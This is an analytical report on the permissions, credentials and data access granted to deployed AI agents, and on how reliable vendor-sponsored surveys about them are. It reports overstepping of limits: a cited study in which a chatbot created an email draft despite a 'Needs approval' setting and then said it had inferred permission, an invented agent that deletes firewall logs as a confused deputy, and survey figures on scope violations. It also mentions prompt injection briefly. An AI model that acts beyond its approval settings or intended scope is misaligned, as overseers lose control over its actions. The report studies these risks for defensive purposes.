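# Permissions and Data Access Granted to Deployed AI Agents: What Surveys, Telemetry and Incidents Show

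## What agent permissions are and how agents get them

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that can use tools to run code, query a database or send a message, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. To do these things inside an organisation, an agent needs permissions, which are rights, recorded in some system, to read, change or delete a resource there. Organisations now give agents permissions over email, customer records, source code and the live systems their business runs on, and often no person checks an individual action before the agent takes it. Evidence on how much of this authority agents hold comes from security surveys, system logs, records of tool use and incident reports, and companies that sell agent security produced a good deal of it.

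Definitions of an agent vary, which affects any count of them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision" to pursue complex goals. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, also includes chat windows that call tools. A support chatbot that looks up an order on request is therefore an agent under South's definition but arguably not under the NIST paper's. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, covers both agents that run from end to end with no active user and agents that act for a user and carry that user's identity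 through the work.

### One action from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and an agent looks up the order. The language model cannot access the order system directly, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, those are a lookup tool and an order number. Software around the model then passes the call to the tool. The tool is often on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard. Some MCP servers are public, so researchers can count them.

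The tool then sends a credential, such as a key or token, to the order system. The order system checks whether the credential is genuine and which identity it belongs to, then whether that identity has permission for this request. If it does, the order system runs the lookup and logs it under that identity. The result goes back to the model, which may well make another call.

The permission check doesn't cover why the agent made the request. If the credential is valid and the permission is sufficient, the action goes through even if the model misread the customer or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an email (a prompt injection).

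In practice, an MCP server usually also has to log in to the system behind it. South notes that the protocol has not fully standardised how, so developers often build their own arrangement. An agent with a narrow token can therefore end up working through a server that has much broader access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, also warns that attackers can exploit systems that check permissions once at start-up and keep relying on the result.

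### Four routes to access

Security teams use the term non-human identity for an account or credential used by software rather than by a person. Agents use these identities, as do backup jobs, websites and other unattended software. Agents get permissions through a non-human identity in three of the four routes, and through a person's identity in the fourth.

The cleanest arrangement gives the agent its own identity. An administrator registers it much like a new employee, with its own keys and permissions and, ideally, an owner, a named person or team responsible for the agent, including reviewing and removing it. Systems check the agent's actions against its own permissions and log them under its name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this arrangement, but it carries a risk because the agent may have more permissions than the person instructing it. In one scenario from the directorate's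 guidance, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An insider without special IT rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Engineers call this a confused deputy.

A workload identity belongs to a running program, whatever that program contains. SPIFFE, an open framework for workload identity, issues the program a cryptographic document that it can show to other services, and software automatically replaces the document before it expires. The program has the permissions that administrators attached to it, and its name appears in the log. South thinks an agent's identity should also include the model and its version, because the agent's behaviour depends on the model. Workload identities also depend on control of the infrastructure, so they are hard to use on another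 company's systems.

Agents can also get permissions through a shared service account. A service account is an account created for software, and several programs often use the same one. An agent that uses a shared account gets every permission anyone has added for the other programs. The log records only the account, so a request from the agent looks the same as one from an old reporting script or from someone who stole the key.

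With delegated access, the agent acts under a person's account or with that person's permissions. The crude way to do this is to give the agent a password or run it on a laptop under the local user account. The agent then gets all of the person's access, and the log attributes its actions to the person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes both practices as common. A better way is to use OAuth, an open standard that lets a person authorise software to hold a token covering only some of that person's rights. The token can also name both the person and the agent, and a system that reads both names can log both. South found that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it.

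The same agent may use more than one route, for example by working for a user in the afternoon and running on its own identity overnight. Surveys have tried to establish how often organisations use each route.

### Credentials and least privilege

A static credential is a key or password that stays valid until someone changes it. According to NIST, a long-lived key is appealing because it is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. But it does not prove who is using it, and anyone who finds it can use it. It also tends to give access to an entire service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs where others can read them. A short-lived credential expires automatically, and its issuer can restrict it to one service and a few actions. Long tasks can outlast it, so developers have to build a safe way to renew it.

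Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does not restrict what the agent itself may do while the token is valid. An agent that keeps renewing an overly broad token keeps the excess permissions, even if each token lasts only an hour.

Least privilege is the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. Any permissions beyond those are excess privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two everyday examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

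The rule of least privilege is tedious to apply to ordinary software but clear enough, because a developer can list what the program will do. An agent, however, works out its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable". An agent with too little access fails partway through the task or keeps requesting more, but granting enough for every eventuality abandons the rule. The question remains open, and NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the draft, is still soliciting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI).

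South adds that an agent's permissions should be consistent with those of the people who will read its output. Otherwise, an agent with access to salary files can reveal their contents to a colleague who lacks that access, without anyone opening a file they shouldn't.

### An invented example: the customer-reply agent

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to draft replies to customers. Setting up a separate identity for the agent would take a week of paperwork, while connecting it through a support employee's account takes two minutes, so the shop uses her account. She is senior, and her account can also export the customer database and delete records. The connection gives the agent access to every function her account can reach in the shop's systems, including these.

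The shop takes two precautions, but nobody thinks about the export button. She has to approve every message before it goes out, and the payment system automatically rejects any refund that arrives through connected software.

| Right the account holds | Does the task need it? | Did the agent use it in month one? | What stands in front of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming messages | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
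| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Read past orders | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Save draft replies | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Send messages | No | No | Employee's approval |
| Issue refunds | No | No | Automatic block |
| Edit customer records | No | Once | Nothing |
| Export the customer database | No | No | Nothing |
| Delete customer records | No | No | Nothing |

The agent needs four rights and has nine. It can use seven of them without approval.

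The single edit was a mistake. A customer mentioned that her sister loved the same frying pan, and the agent changed the customer's delivery address to the sister's. The next parcel went there. The log records the change as the employee's. This was a scope violation, an action beyond what the operators intended, but the agent's permissions allowed it.

### Five quantities that reports confuse

The agent in this example was granted nine rights. It used four of them, five exceeded what its task required, it could use seven without supervision, and one led to harm. All five figures describe the same agent in the same month, and a careless headline writer could report any of them as the number of "risky permissions".

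Use and need are the easiest pair to confuse, because systems log which permissions an agent uses but not which it needs. Studies therefore often infer excess privilege from unused permissions. In the shop example, five permissions went unused and five exceed the task, but they are not the same five. Treating unused permissions as excess would wrongly include access to past orders, which the agent will need when someone asks about one. It would also miss the permission to edit records, which the agent used to make the change that sent a parcel to the wrong house.

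The excess rights and the unsupervised rights also overlap only partly. Two of the five excess rights, sending and refunds, are subject to some check, and the task needs four of the seven unsupervised rights. Editing, exporting and deleting are both excess and unsupervised, so they are the rights to remove first.

The harm an agent has caused is a poor guide to what its permissions allow. The shop's only harm that month was one misdirected parcel, but the export right, which has caused no trouble, could lose it the entire customer database. Counting rights also gives reading a message the same weight as deleting a customer. And the count understates the excess access, because drafting a reply requires only the record of the customer who wrote in, while the account can open every customer's record.

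The fourth quantity, unsupervised authority, is the set of actions that an agent's permissions allow and that neither require a person's approval nor are blocked automatically. It covers what an agent could do, so two agents with the same set-up have the same unsupervised authority even if only one behaves well.

Two separate decisions determine how much unsupervised authority an agent has. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes an agent's action space, the set of actions its tools make possible, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. An agent has little unsupervised authority if a person must approve every action, however broad its tools, or if it needs no approval but can only read a public timetable. Tools also differ in how much of an account they let an agent use. With a tool that only saves drafts, the shop's agent could not have used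 the export function, whatever the employee's account allowed, but with control of a web browser logged in as her, it could have used all nine rights.

### Approval before, logging after

A log lets someone find out later what an agent did, but it does not reduce the agent's unsupervised authority. Whether finding out later helps depends on the action. The shop can correct an address, or restore deleted records if it kept a backup, but it cannot recall an exported database. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval and live interruption during the work, and auditing and reversibility after it. It also wants agents kept where they cannot write to the logs.

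NIST warns that people who face constant approval requests can develop consent fatigue and start clicking "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. Actions they approve without reading the request still count as approved, so any measure of unsupervised authority that relies on settings probably underestimates it.

Agents can also act without the approval their settings appear to require. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set its permission to "Needs approval". Data in the browser console marked the action as needing no approval, and when they asked the chatbot why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a language model sometimes reviews actions in the user's place, though the software was closed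 and they could only observe it from outside. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely.

An email draft is harmless, and it is what the invented shop originally wanted. An AI reviewer is hard to fit into the definition. It can refuse an action, so it works somewhat like an automatic block, but nobody can list in advance what it will refuse. The cautious approach is to count any action it might allow as unsupervised.

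## How the surveys were made

Nine surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked people in organisations what access their AI agents have and how the organisations control it. Software companies paid for eight of them, and all eight companies sell a product for the problem their survey describes. None of the nine comes from a government, a university or a statistical office.

Three of the sponsors hired market research firms and described the work in press releases: SailPoint (2025), Teleport (2026) and Gravitee (*AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, 2026). VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran its own survey, *The agent security gap*, and names no sponsor.

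The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association whose members include companies and individual practitioners, ran the other five surveys. Strata paid for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, which the CSA summarised in February (CSA, 2026), and Token Security paid for *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, which the CSA summarised in April (CSA, 2026). *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (CSA, 2026) is based on Zenity's survey. Oasis paid for *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (CSA, 2026), and its sample size is in the press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (CSA, 2026). Baron (2026) wrote up the survey for Aembit.

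| Sponsor | What it sells | Who ran the survey | Fieldwork | Number | Respondents | Meaning of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Identity security software | Dimensional Research | Not stated; published May 2025 | 353 | IT professionals with security duties at large companies, five continents | Autonomous systems that perceive, decide and act towards goals |
| Teleport | Identity and access software for infrastructure | Eleven Market Research | December 2025 | 205 | Senior security and infrastructure leaders, organisations of 500 to over 10,000 staff | Mostly asks about "AI systems" in general |
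| Gravitee | Software for managing APIs and agents | Opinion Matters | December 2025 | 750 | Technology executives and platform heads, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, firms of 250 or more staff | "Digital workers" that do complex tasks without human interference |
| VentureBeat | Technology news | VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 | Managers, specialists and executives, organisations of over 100 staff | No definition given |
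| Strata | Software that manages human and agent identities | Cloud Security Alliance | September and October 2025 | 285 | IT and security professionals | None in the release, which admits confusion over the term |
| Zenity | Security and governance platform for agents | Cloud Security Alliance | September and November 2025 | 445 | IT and security professionals | None in the release |
| Aembit | Access management for agents and other software | Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 228 | IT and security professionals | None in Baron |
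| Token Security | Software that finds agents and limits their access | Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 | IT and security professionals | None in the release |
| Oasis | Management of non-human identities | Cloud Security Alliance | August and September 2025 | 383 | IT and security professionals | Asked about "AI identities", which most took to include service accounts, keys and chatbots |

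Gravitee's figures are reported with two different sample sizes. Gravitee attributes three results to its 750 respondents: 3 million agents at large US and UK firms, 47% of agents without active monitoring and security, and 88% of firms with a confirmed or suspected incident. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* attributes the same 88% to a Gravitee sample of 919 executives and practitioners. It gives two more results for that sample, 82% of executives who trust their policies and 21% with a view of what agents do at runtime. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The sample of 750 is safer to cite for the 88%, because Gravitee published those respondents' job titles and countries and the month of the survey.

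CIO Influence published the results of a newer Gravitee poll of 750 technology executives, and Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) covers a third wave, with 900 respondents, released in November. VentureBeat polled 110 organisations in April and May 2026, before its June survey, using differently worded questions. It later ran another survey, *Agentic security*.

### Who paid and who wrote the questions

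In all five CSA surveys, the sponsor paid for the work and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's analysts. The analysts then analysed and interpreted the answers. Aembit, one of the sponsors, sells identity-based access control, and Baron concludes that organisations need "identity-centric" controls. That may well be true, but the survey had few questions about other remedies, so its results were unlikely to support recommending one.

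Some of the questions are also easy to agree with. In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need, but that includes the 53% of all respondents who chose "somewhat agree". A respondent could give that answer after reading the news, without having checked any agent's permissions.

Summaries can then make the answers sound worse. Baron found that 32% of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The executive summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, a group that would include anyone who can usually tell. In the Zenity survey, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, but Zenity's chief executive, in the same press release, called such violations routine for "9 in 10". He apparently got that figure by counting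 everyone except the 8% who said it never happens.

Survey results are somewhat more credible when they don't help the sponsor sell its product. For example, Token Security sells tools for controlling agents, yet only 13% of respondents in its survey reported fully autonomous operation, and 66% reported clear guardrails.

### Who answered, and the margin of error

Most of the surveys' publishers say little about how they recruited respondents. SailPoint invited people with suitable jobs but does not say where it found them or how many did not respond. Teleport says it held "qualitative interviews" with its 205 leaders, although it reports all its results as percentages, and it does not explain how it chose them. Gravitee lists only job titles and firm sizes. Baron gives no recruitment method beyond the word "online", and neither do the CSA's press releases for the other four. VentureBeat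 is the most candid, saying that its sample is self-selected, skews towards mid-sized firms and should be treated as "a directional signal rather than a precise measurement".

For a random sample, statisticians put the margin of error at 95% confidence at

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. Take the Aembit survey, with 228 respondents, and an answer that half of them gave. Then p(1−p) is 0.25, dividing by 228 gives about 0.0011, and the square root of that is about 0.033. Multiplied by 1.96, it comes to 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points either way. The same sum gives 3.6 points for Gravitee's 750 and 9.5 for VentureBeat's 107.

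Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. VentureBeat found that 47 of 74 organisations whose agents share credentials had suffered an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of 22 where every agent has its own identity. VentureBeat thinks this gap of 22.6 percentage points "suggests significance". The 95% margin of error on the gap is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two groups' p(1−p)/n terms, where p is the share of a group reporting an incident or near-miss and n is the group's size. That margin is 23.3 points, so the difference would narrowly fail the usual significance test even if the sample had been random. VentureBeat describes the link as an association, not proven causation.

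None of the nine describes a random sample. The margin-of-error formula covers only chance variation, and it assumes that everyone in the population was equally likely to be selected. Suppose that 40% of organisations have agents with excess privilege, and that people at those organisations are twice as likely to fill in a survey about it. The survey result would then be about 57%. With 228 respondents, the formula would give a range of roughly 51% to 64%, which excludes the true figure of 40%. A larger sample would only narrow the range around the same wrong figure.

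The surveys could instead undercount incidents if people keep quiet about embarrassing ones. A statistical office could avoid much of this bias by drawing firms at random from a business register and following up with those that don't reply.

### Organisations are not agents

A percentage of organisations can't be read as a percentage of agents. If ten organisations had 100 agents each, and six of them had a single agent on a shared account, a survey would correctly report that 60% of organisations let agents use shared accounts. Only 6 of the 1,000 agents, or 0.6%, would be using one.

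The Aembit survey let respondents choose several answers to its question about agent identities. The shares add up to 174%, so they don't show how many agents use each kind of account. In the same survey, 18% of respondents said their organisations use no agents, and Baron doesn't say whether they answered the later questions. If they did, they were describing agents their organisations don't have. If they didn't, about 187 respondents remain and the margin of error grows to 7.2 points.

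Gravitee also used its survey to estimate the total number of agents at large firms in the US and UK. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains the calculation. Gravitee multiplied the mean number of agents per surveyed firm, 36.9, by government estimates of the number of businesses with at least 250 employees (77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK), which gave about 3.1 million agents. This assumes that the surveyed firms are representative, that their executives know how many agents they have, and that a few firms with very many agents did not inflate the mean. When Gravitee repeated the exercise, the estimate rose to 7.2 million within six months. With the same business counts, that would require a mean of about 84 agents per firm.

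The "1.5 million" in the headline is 47% of that total, but multiplying the two is wrong even if the total is right, because the 47% is an average of the percentages that individual firms gave. If one firm fails to monitor 9 of its 10 agents and another fails to monitor 99 of its 990, their percentages are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. But only 108 of the 1,000 agents, about 11%, go unmonitored.

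CSO Online reports that 53% of agents are unmonitored, while Gravitee reports 47%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody probably confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one. Gravitee's figures for five industries range from 42% to 50% unmonitored, so 47% is the more plausible average.

### What one respondent can know

Each answer comes from one person, who may not know what other teams are running. In the Token Security survey, 68% expressed high confidence in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey by Okta, another identity company, of over 300 security chiefs and executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents are or what they can access. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey in which only 49% of organisations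 could audit every agent action, so the rest can hardly give a reliable account of everything their agents did.

Answers about confidence are especially weak evidence of what agents can access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security company. Of those surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Answers about what the organisation has done are better evidence, though they can also be wrong. In VentureBeat's survey, about 34 respondents said that every agent has its own identity, but VentureBeat counted only 22 organisations in that group when it compared incident rates. About a dozen of the 34 seem to have also ticked an answer saying that some agents share credentials.

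The answers also depend on what respondents thought an agent was. Gravitee's description might exclude an assistant that waits for a person's approval. In the Oasis survey, most respondents counted API keys as AI identities, though a key is only something an agent might use. In Aembit's survey, 63% of respondents agreed that teams within their organisation describe agents inconsistently. Two people with identical systems could therefore report very different numbers of agents.

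### Why the surveys are still useful

Still, the surveys have the large advantage of questioning people with inside knowledge. Organisations keep their access settings private, so an outsider cannot look through a bank's list of agent accounts, but the bank's security staff can. Employees can also report facts that leave little trace in logs, such as whether their company has a formal process for retiring old agents and which team is responsible for them.

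Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the research the firm sees and carries out finds a gap between agent deployment and security. This repetition adds some support for the finding, but less than it appears to, because most of the sponsors have the same commercial interest in finding a gap and the CSA ran its five surveys within six months. Those five surveys have 1,759 responses in total, and some people may have answered more than once.

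The surveys don't always agree. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. In the Token Security survey, only a few months later, 65% reported an agent-related incident. Random sampling error would explain a gap of about 6.5 points, not 18, so the surveys must also have differed in some other way, such as the wording of the questions, the people surveyed or what those people considered an agent.

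Findings are more persuasive when surveys with different backers agree. In the Aembit survey, 43% of respondents said that agents use shared service accounts. VentureBeat's survey, which no agent-security company paid for, found that at least some agents share credentials at 69% of organisations. The questions differ too much for the two figures to be averaged, but both suggest that sharing is common.

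## What surveys say agents can reach, and through whose accounts

The Aembit survey has the most detailed figures on which systems agents access. Respondents could choose more than one system. Baron found that 15% of respondents had no agents in production. They presumably chose no systems, so the last column shows each share recalculated without them.

| System | Example | All respondents | Without the 15% |
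|---|---|---|---|
| Internal applications or APIs (interfaces between programs) | A shop's own order system | 56% | 66% |
| SaaS applications (software a supplier runs online) | Email, sales records | 49% | 58% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Rented servers and storage | 44% | 52% |
| Data platforms | A central store of customer data | 37% | 44% |
| Development pipelines | Software that tests and releases new code | 35% | 41% |
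| Endpoints | Staff laptops and phones | 34% | 40% |

The last column adds up to about 300%, so an organisation with agents in production has them in three of these six kinds of system on average.

Respondents said only that agents "interact" with these systems, which could mean reading a stock level or deleting a server. The survey doesn't break the results down by type of permission. Development pipelines ranked fifth but probably deserve more attention than that, because an agent that can change a pipeline can change the software a company gives its customers.

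Some agents also reach tools and data outside the company. In the survey that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, ran for Cequence Security, 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol without restriction (Cequence Security, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 2026).

Employees also connect AI tools to work accounts and data themselves, sometimes perhaps without the knowledge of the security managers who answer surveys. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, workers give AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases, and 16% routinely share login credentials and passwords with them. Okta counts chatbots and writing assistants as AI tools, so the 16% isn't specific to agents.

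### Sensitive data

For SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), the full report on its survey, Dimensional Research asked respondents whether, in their experience, AI agents "will" have access to sensitive company information. Of the respondents, 53% said yes, 37% said no and 10% didn't know. Because the question used the future tense, some of the yes answers may describe plans.

SailPoint treats the 53% as a share of agents and writes that 58% of "those AI agents" access the information daily. If the 58% is instead a share of the respondents who said yes, then about 31% of all respondents (0.58 × 53%) reported daily access. The executive summary puts the share at "over half".

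SailPoint lists customer data, financial records, intellectual property, legal documents and supply chain transactions among the information agents handle, but gives no percentage for any. It infers the range of data partly from which teams use agents, including customer service (46%) and human resources (23%). This is weak evidence, because a human resources agent might write job adverts without opening personnel files.

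Newer surveys have higher figures. 1Password, which sells password and credential software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026, and 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information (Help Net Security, *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 2026). Akeyless, which sells software for managing credentials, reports a share of more than eight in ten among 400 IT and security leaders in *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*.

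Agents probably gained access to more sensitive data between 2025 and 2026, because companies were deploying more of them. But the figures of 53%, 71% and over 80% don't measure the size of the increase, because three different groups answered three different questions, and each respondent decided what counted as sensitive.

### Whose identity the agent uses

In the Aembit survey, 52% of respondents said their agents use an application or workload identity, which belongs to a running program. Shared or generic service accounts came next at 43%, then a dedicated identity for the agent (36%) and a person's identity (31%). Another 12% didn't know.

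These figures don't establish the claim in Baron's heading that most agents borrow an identity. The most common answer was a workload identity, which isn't necessarily borrowed, although an agent built into a larger application may use the application's identity. Respondents could also choose several answers, so the 43% with shared accounts and the 31% with agents under a person's identity may largely overlap. The share of organisations with agents on at least one of these two kinds of borrowed identity is therefore between 43%, if the groups overlap completely, and 74%, if they don't overlap at all.

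In VentureBeat's survey, 48% of respondents said some of their agents had their own identities but many still shared credentials. 32% said their agents mostly ran on shared API keys or on credentials borrowed from people and service accounts. Some respondents chose both answers, and together the two groups make up the 69% with any credential sharing. Sharing is therefore widespread, but it is the main arrangement at only about a third of these organisations. VentureBeat's later survey put credential sharing at nearly two-thirds, close to the earlier result.

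EMA's survey for Cequence found much less credential sharing than VentureBeat's. SecureWorld reports that 54.5% of organisations require a unique identity for each agent and enforce the rule, 32.2% have the rule but don't enforce it consistently, and only 3% acknowledge that agents share or inherit credentials. The 3% surely underestimates sharing, because organisations that don't enforce their rule consistently may well have agents on shared accounts too. But even if all of the 32.2% had some sharing, the total would be about 35%, roughly half of VentureBeat's figure. EMA asked about a rule, while VentureBeat asked about credentials in use, and people may give a rosier answer about the rule.

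In SailPoint's survey, 64% of respondents said that a typical agent needs more than one identity to reach the systems and data it uses. An agent with separate, narrow identities for email and invoices may have less access than an agent with a single powerful account, but its actions are harder to piece together afterwards.

### How organisations decide what an agent may do

An agent can have its own identity without having permissions chosen for it. In Aembit's survey, the Cloud Security Alliance asked how an agent's access is typically determined. The agent's own permissions were the answer for 18% of respondents, half the share who reported dedicated identities. The most common answer was predefined rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%). Another 11% said access depends on a shared account, 4% said nobody explicitly limits it,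 and 16% were unsure.

The 25% figure for predefined rules is hard to interpret because a predefined rule could let an agent read one folder or the whole file server. The 11% is much lower than the 43% who reported shared service accounts, so many organisations may have shared accounts without usually setting an agent's access through them.

An agent that uses the requester's permissions avoids the confused deputy problem, because it can never do more than the person instructing it could. But those permissions are broad enough for the person's whole job, even when the agent is doing a ten-minute task.

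Nineteen percent of respondents said agents often inherit access originally intended for a person or another system, 33% said sometimes, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% were unsure. An agent designed to work within its user's permissions could count as inheriting them, so the 52% who answered "often" or "sometimes" probably include some organisations with a sensible design.

### How a borrowed account creates excess privilege

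A hypothetical accountant started in payroll and moved to purchasing three years ago. Her account still lets her open the payroll records because nobody removed that permission, and it now also lets her approve supplier payments. She connects an agent through her account and asks it to match invoices with orders, which requires reading two folders.

When an agent uses an employee's account, the system checks the account's permissions and not the task. If the employee can open payroll records and approve payments, the agent can too, unless the connection uses a token or tool that narrows its access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports the same problem, citing a survey by Delinea, an identity security company. IT leaders in that survey limit an agent to an employee's existing permissions, which may include privileges the employee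 built up over years.

The accountant may have forgotten that she can open the payroll records, and until now that helped protect them. An agent using her account chooses its own steps, so if an invoice mentions a staff bonus, it may look for the bonus in those records.

The excess access is then difficult to remove. Taking payment approval away from the account would stop the agent from approving payments, but also stop the accountant from doing her job. If she is promoted and gets access to the company's bank accounts, the agent gets it on the same day. Baron points out that agents inherit permissions automatically, but someone often has to cut them back manually.

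An agent on a shared service account accumulates unneeded permissions as more programs use the account. Suppose five programs, one of them the agent, share an account, and each needs four permissions that the others don't. The account then holds 20 permissions, 16 more than the agent needs. If a developer adds a sixth program that needs four new permissions, the agent's excess rises to 20, even though nobody has changed the agent.

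In a paper on agent security for businesses, OpenAI wants security teams to verify whom an agent acts for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Letting the agent use that person's account can help with verification, but it doesn't set bounds for the task.

Convenience may explain much of the borrowing. Asked how much engineering work it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login arrangements, 17% of Aembit's respondents estimated less than a day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days, and 7% more than ten days, while 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts when the proper arrangement takes this long. The survey didn't test that explanation, but it is plausible.

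### Do agents have more access than they need?

In Aembit's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need. Yet 57% were moderately (40%) or very (17%) confident that agents in their own organisations had clearly defined identities and suitably limited access. The two shares add up to 131%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 31% of respondents gave both answers.

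Those answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A respondent could think that agents get too much access at other companies, or that her own company's agents have a little more than they need. When respondents described their concerns in their own words, 24% of the answers mentioned excessive access. It was the most common theme, so the worry is real, but it came up far less often than when the questionnaire stated it for them.

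In Teleport's survey, 70% of respondents said AI systems have more access than a person in the same role would get (Pitts, 2026, *2026 Research*). 51% said slightly more and 19% said significantly more. The 19% is the more worrying figure, because "slightly" is vague.

In Teleport's survey, "AI" also covers much more than agents. The most common use, at 62%, was search and questions through a chat window. 79% of organisations were evaluating or deploying agentic AI, so at least a fifth of respondents had no agents to describe, and those still evaluating agents may have had none in use.

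An agent with more access than a person doesn't necessarily have too much. A program that looks for faults across a company's servers may need to read logs from every team, although no single engineer can read them all. In SailPoint's survey, 54% said that agents "often require" access to more systems and data than people do. In its text, SailPoint describes this as agents often having broader access, which leaves out the possibility that they need it. An agent with far less access than its user could still have too much, for example if it only needs to read one calendar.

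In 1Password's survey, agents at about four in ten organisations reach data that nobody had approved. Help Net Security adds that agents across the survey touched roughly twice as much data as people had approved, though respondents can only have estimated that ratio. One respondent, who runs IT operations at a mid-sized company, said that an agent with overly broad permissions took data from the wrong system, and that it took the company a while to trace the resulting errors in its reports.

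In Cequence's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents don't have too much access. But TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that the two-thirds who don't apply least privilege rely on broad standing permissions that remain in place between tasks.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit | Agents often receive more access than necessary | 74%, including 21% who strongly agree | The task |
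| Teleport | AI has more access than a person in the same role | 70%, including 19% who say significantly more | A person |
| SailPoint | Agents often require access to more systems and data | 54% | A person |
| 1Password | Agents reach data outside their approval | About 40% | Someone's approval |
| Cequence | Their own agents don't have more access than they need | 94% | The task |
| Cequence | They give agents least-privilege access | 33% | The task |

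The 74% and 94% in the table are the shares of respondents who agreed with a statement, one reassuring and the other worrying. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may explain why the two figures seem to conflict. No figure in the table is based on a count of permissions. System logs can provide such counts, at least for unused permissions.

Many organisations seem to have agents with more privilege than they need, given that agents often use borrowed accounts and few organisations say they apply least privilege. The surveys don't show how many agents are affected or how many unnecessary permissions a typical one has.

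### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Aembit's finding on this question has come to sound more alarming as people have repeated it. In the body of the report, Baron accurately describes the 68% as unable to distinguish agent from human actions "very clearly", but the executive summary omits "very".

Later coverage did not restore the word "very". Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* says that most organisations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity. By October, ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* was reporting that 68% of organisations "can't accurately identify AI agent activity" compared with human activity.

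The strong version is hard to believe because 69% of respondents in the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or whoever initiated them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of respondents are in both this group and the 68%. It would be odd to be able to trace an agent's action to its origin without knowing that an agent took it. Still, 44% of all respondents only somewhat agreed that they could trace actions, so the 69% calls for the same caution as the 74% on excess access.

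At the 31% of organisations where some agents act under a person's identity, a log may contain only that person's name. Estimates of how many organisations can trace agents' actions differ partly because the survey questions set different standards. Delinea (2026) found that 36% of IT leaders can always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to a named person who authorised it. ITPro reports that in a survey by Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, 12.5% could consistently trace a complete path across all their agents, from the first instruction to the outcome. Respondents with a single exception have to say no when a question includes "always", "consistently" or "all".

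### Keys, passwords and tokens

Agents appear to use much the same credentials as older software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), reporting on the Strata survey, lists static API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts as the most common ways for agents to log in. In Teleport's survey, 67% of organisations reported relying heavily on static credentials. Pitts doesn't limit that figure to agents, so it may include credentials that people and ordinary programs use.

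All 400 respondents to Akeyless's survey used some kind of persistent credential for agents, a category that included OAuth tokens and service accounts as well as API keys and static secrets. That definition is so broad that the 100% figure is not very surprising: some OAuth tokens expire within an hour, and a service account can use short-lived credentials. The survey's other results are more informative. Only 45% of respondents used short-lived credentials at all, and just 44% knew where all their agents' credentials were stored, which an organisation needs to know to replace a stolen key.

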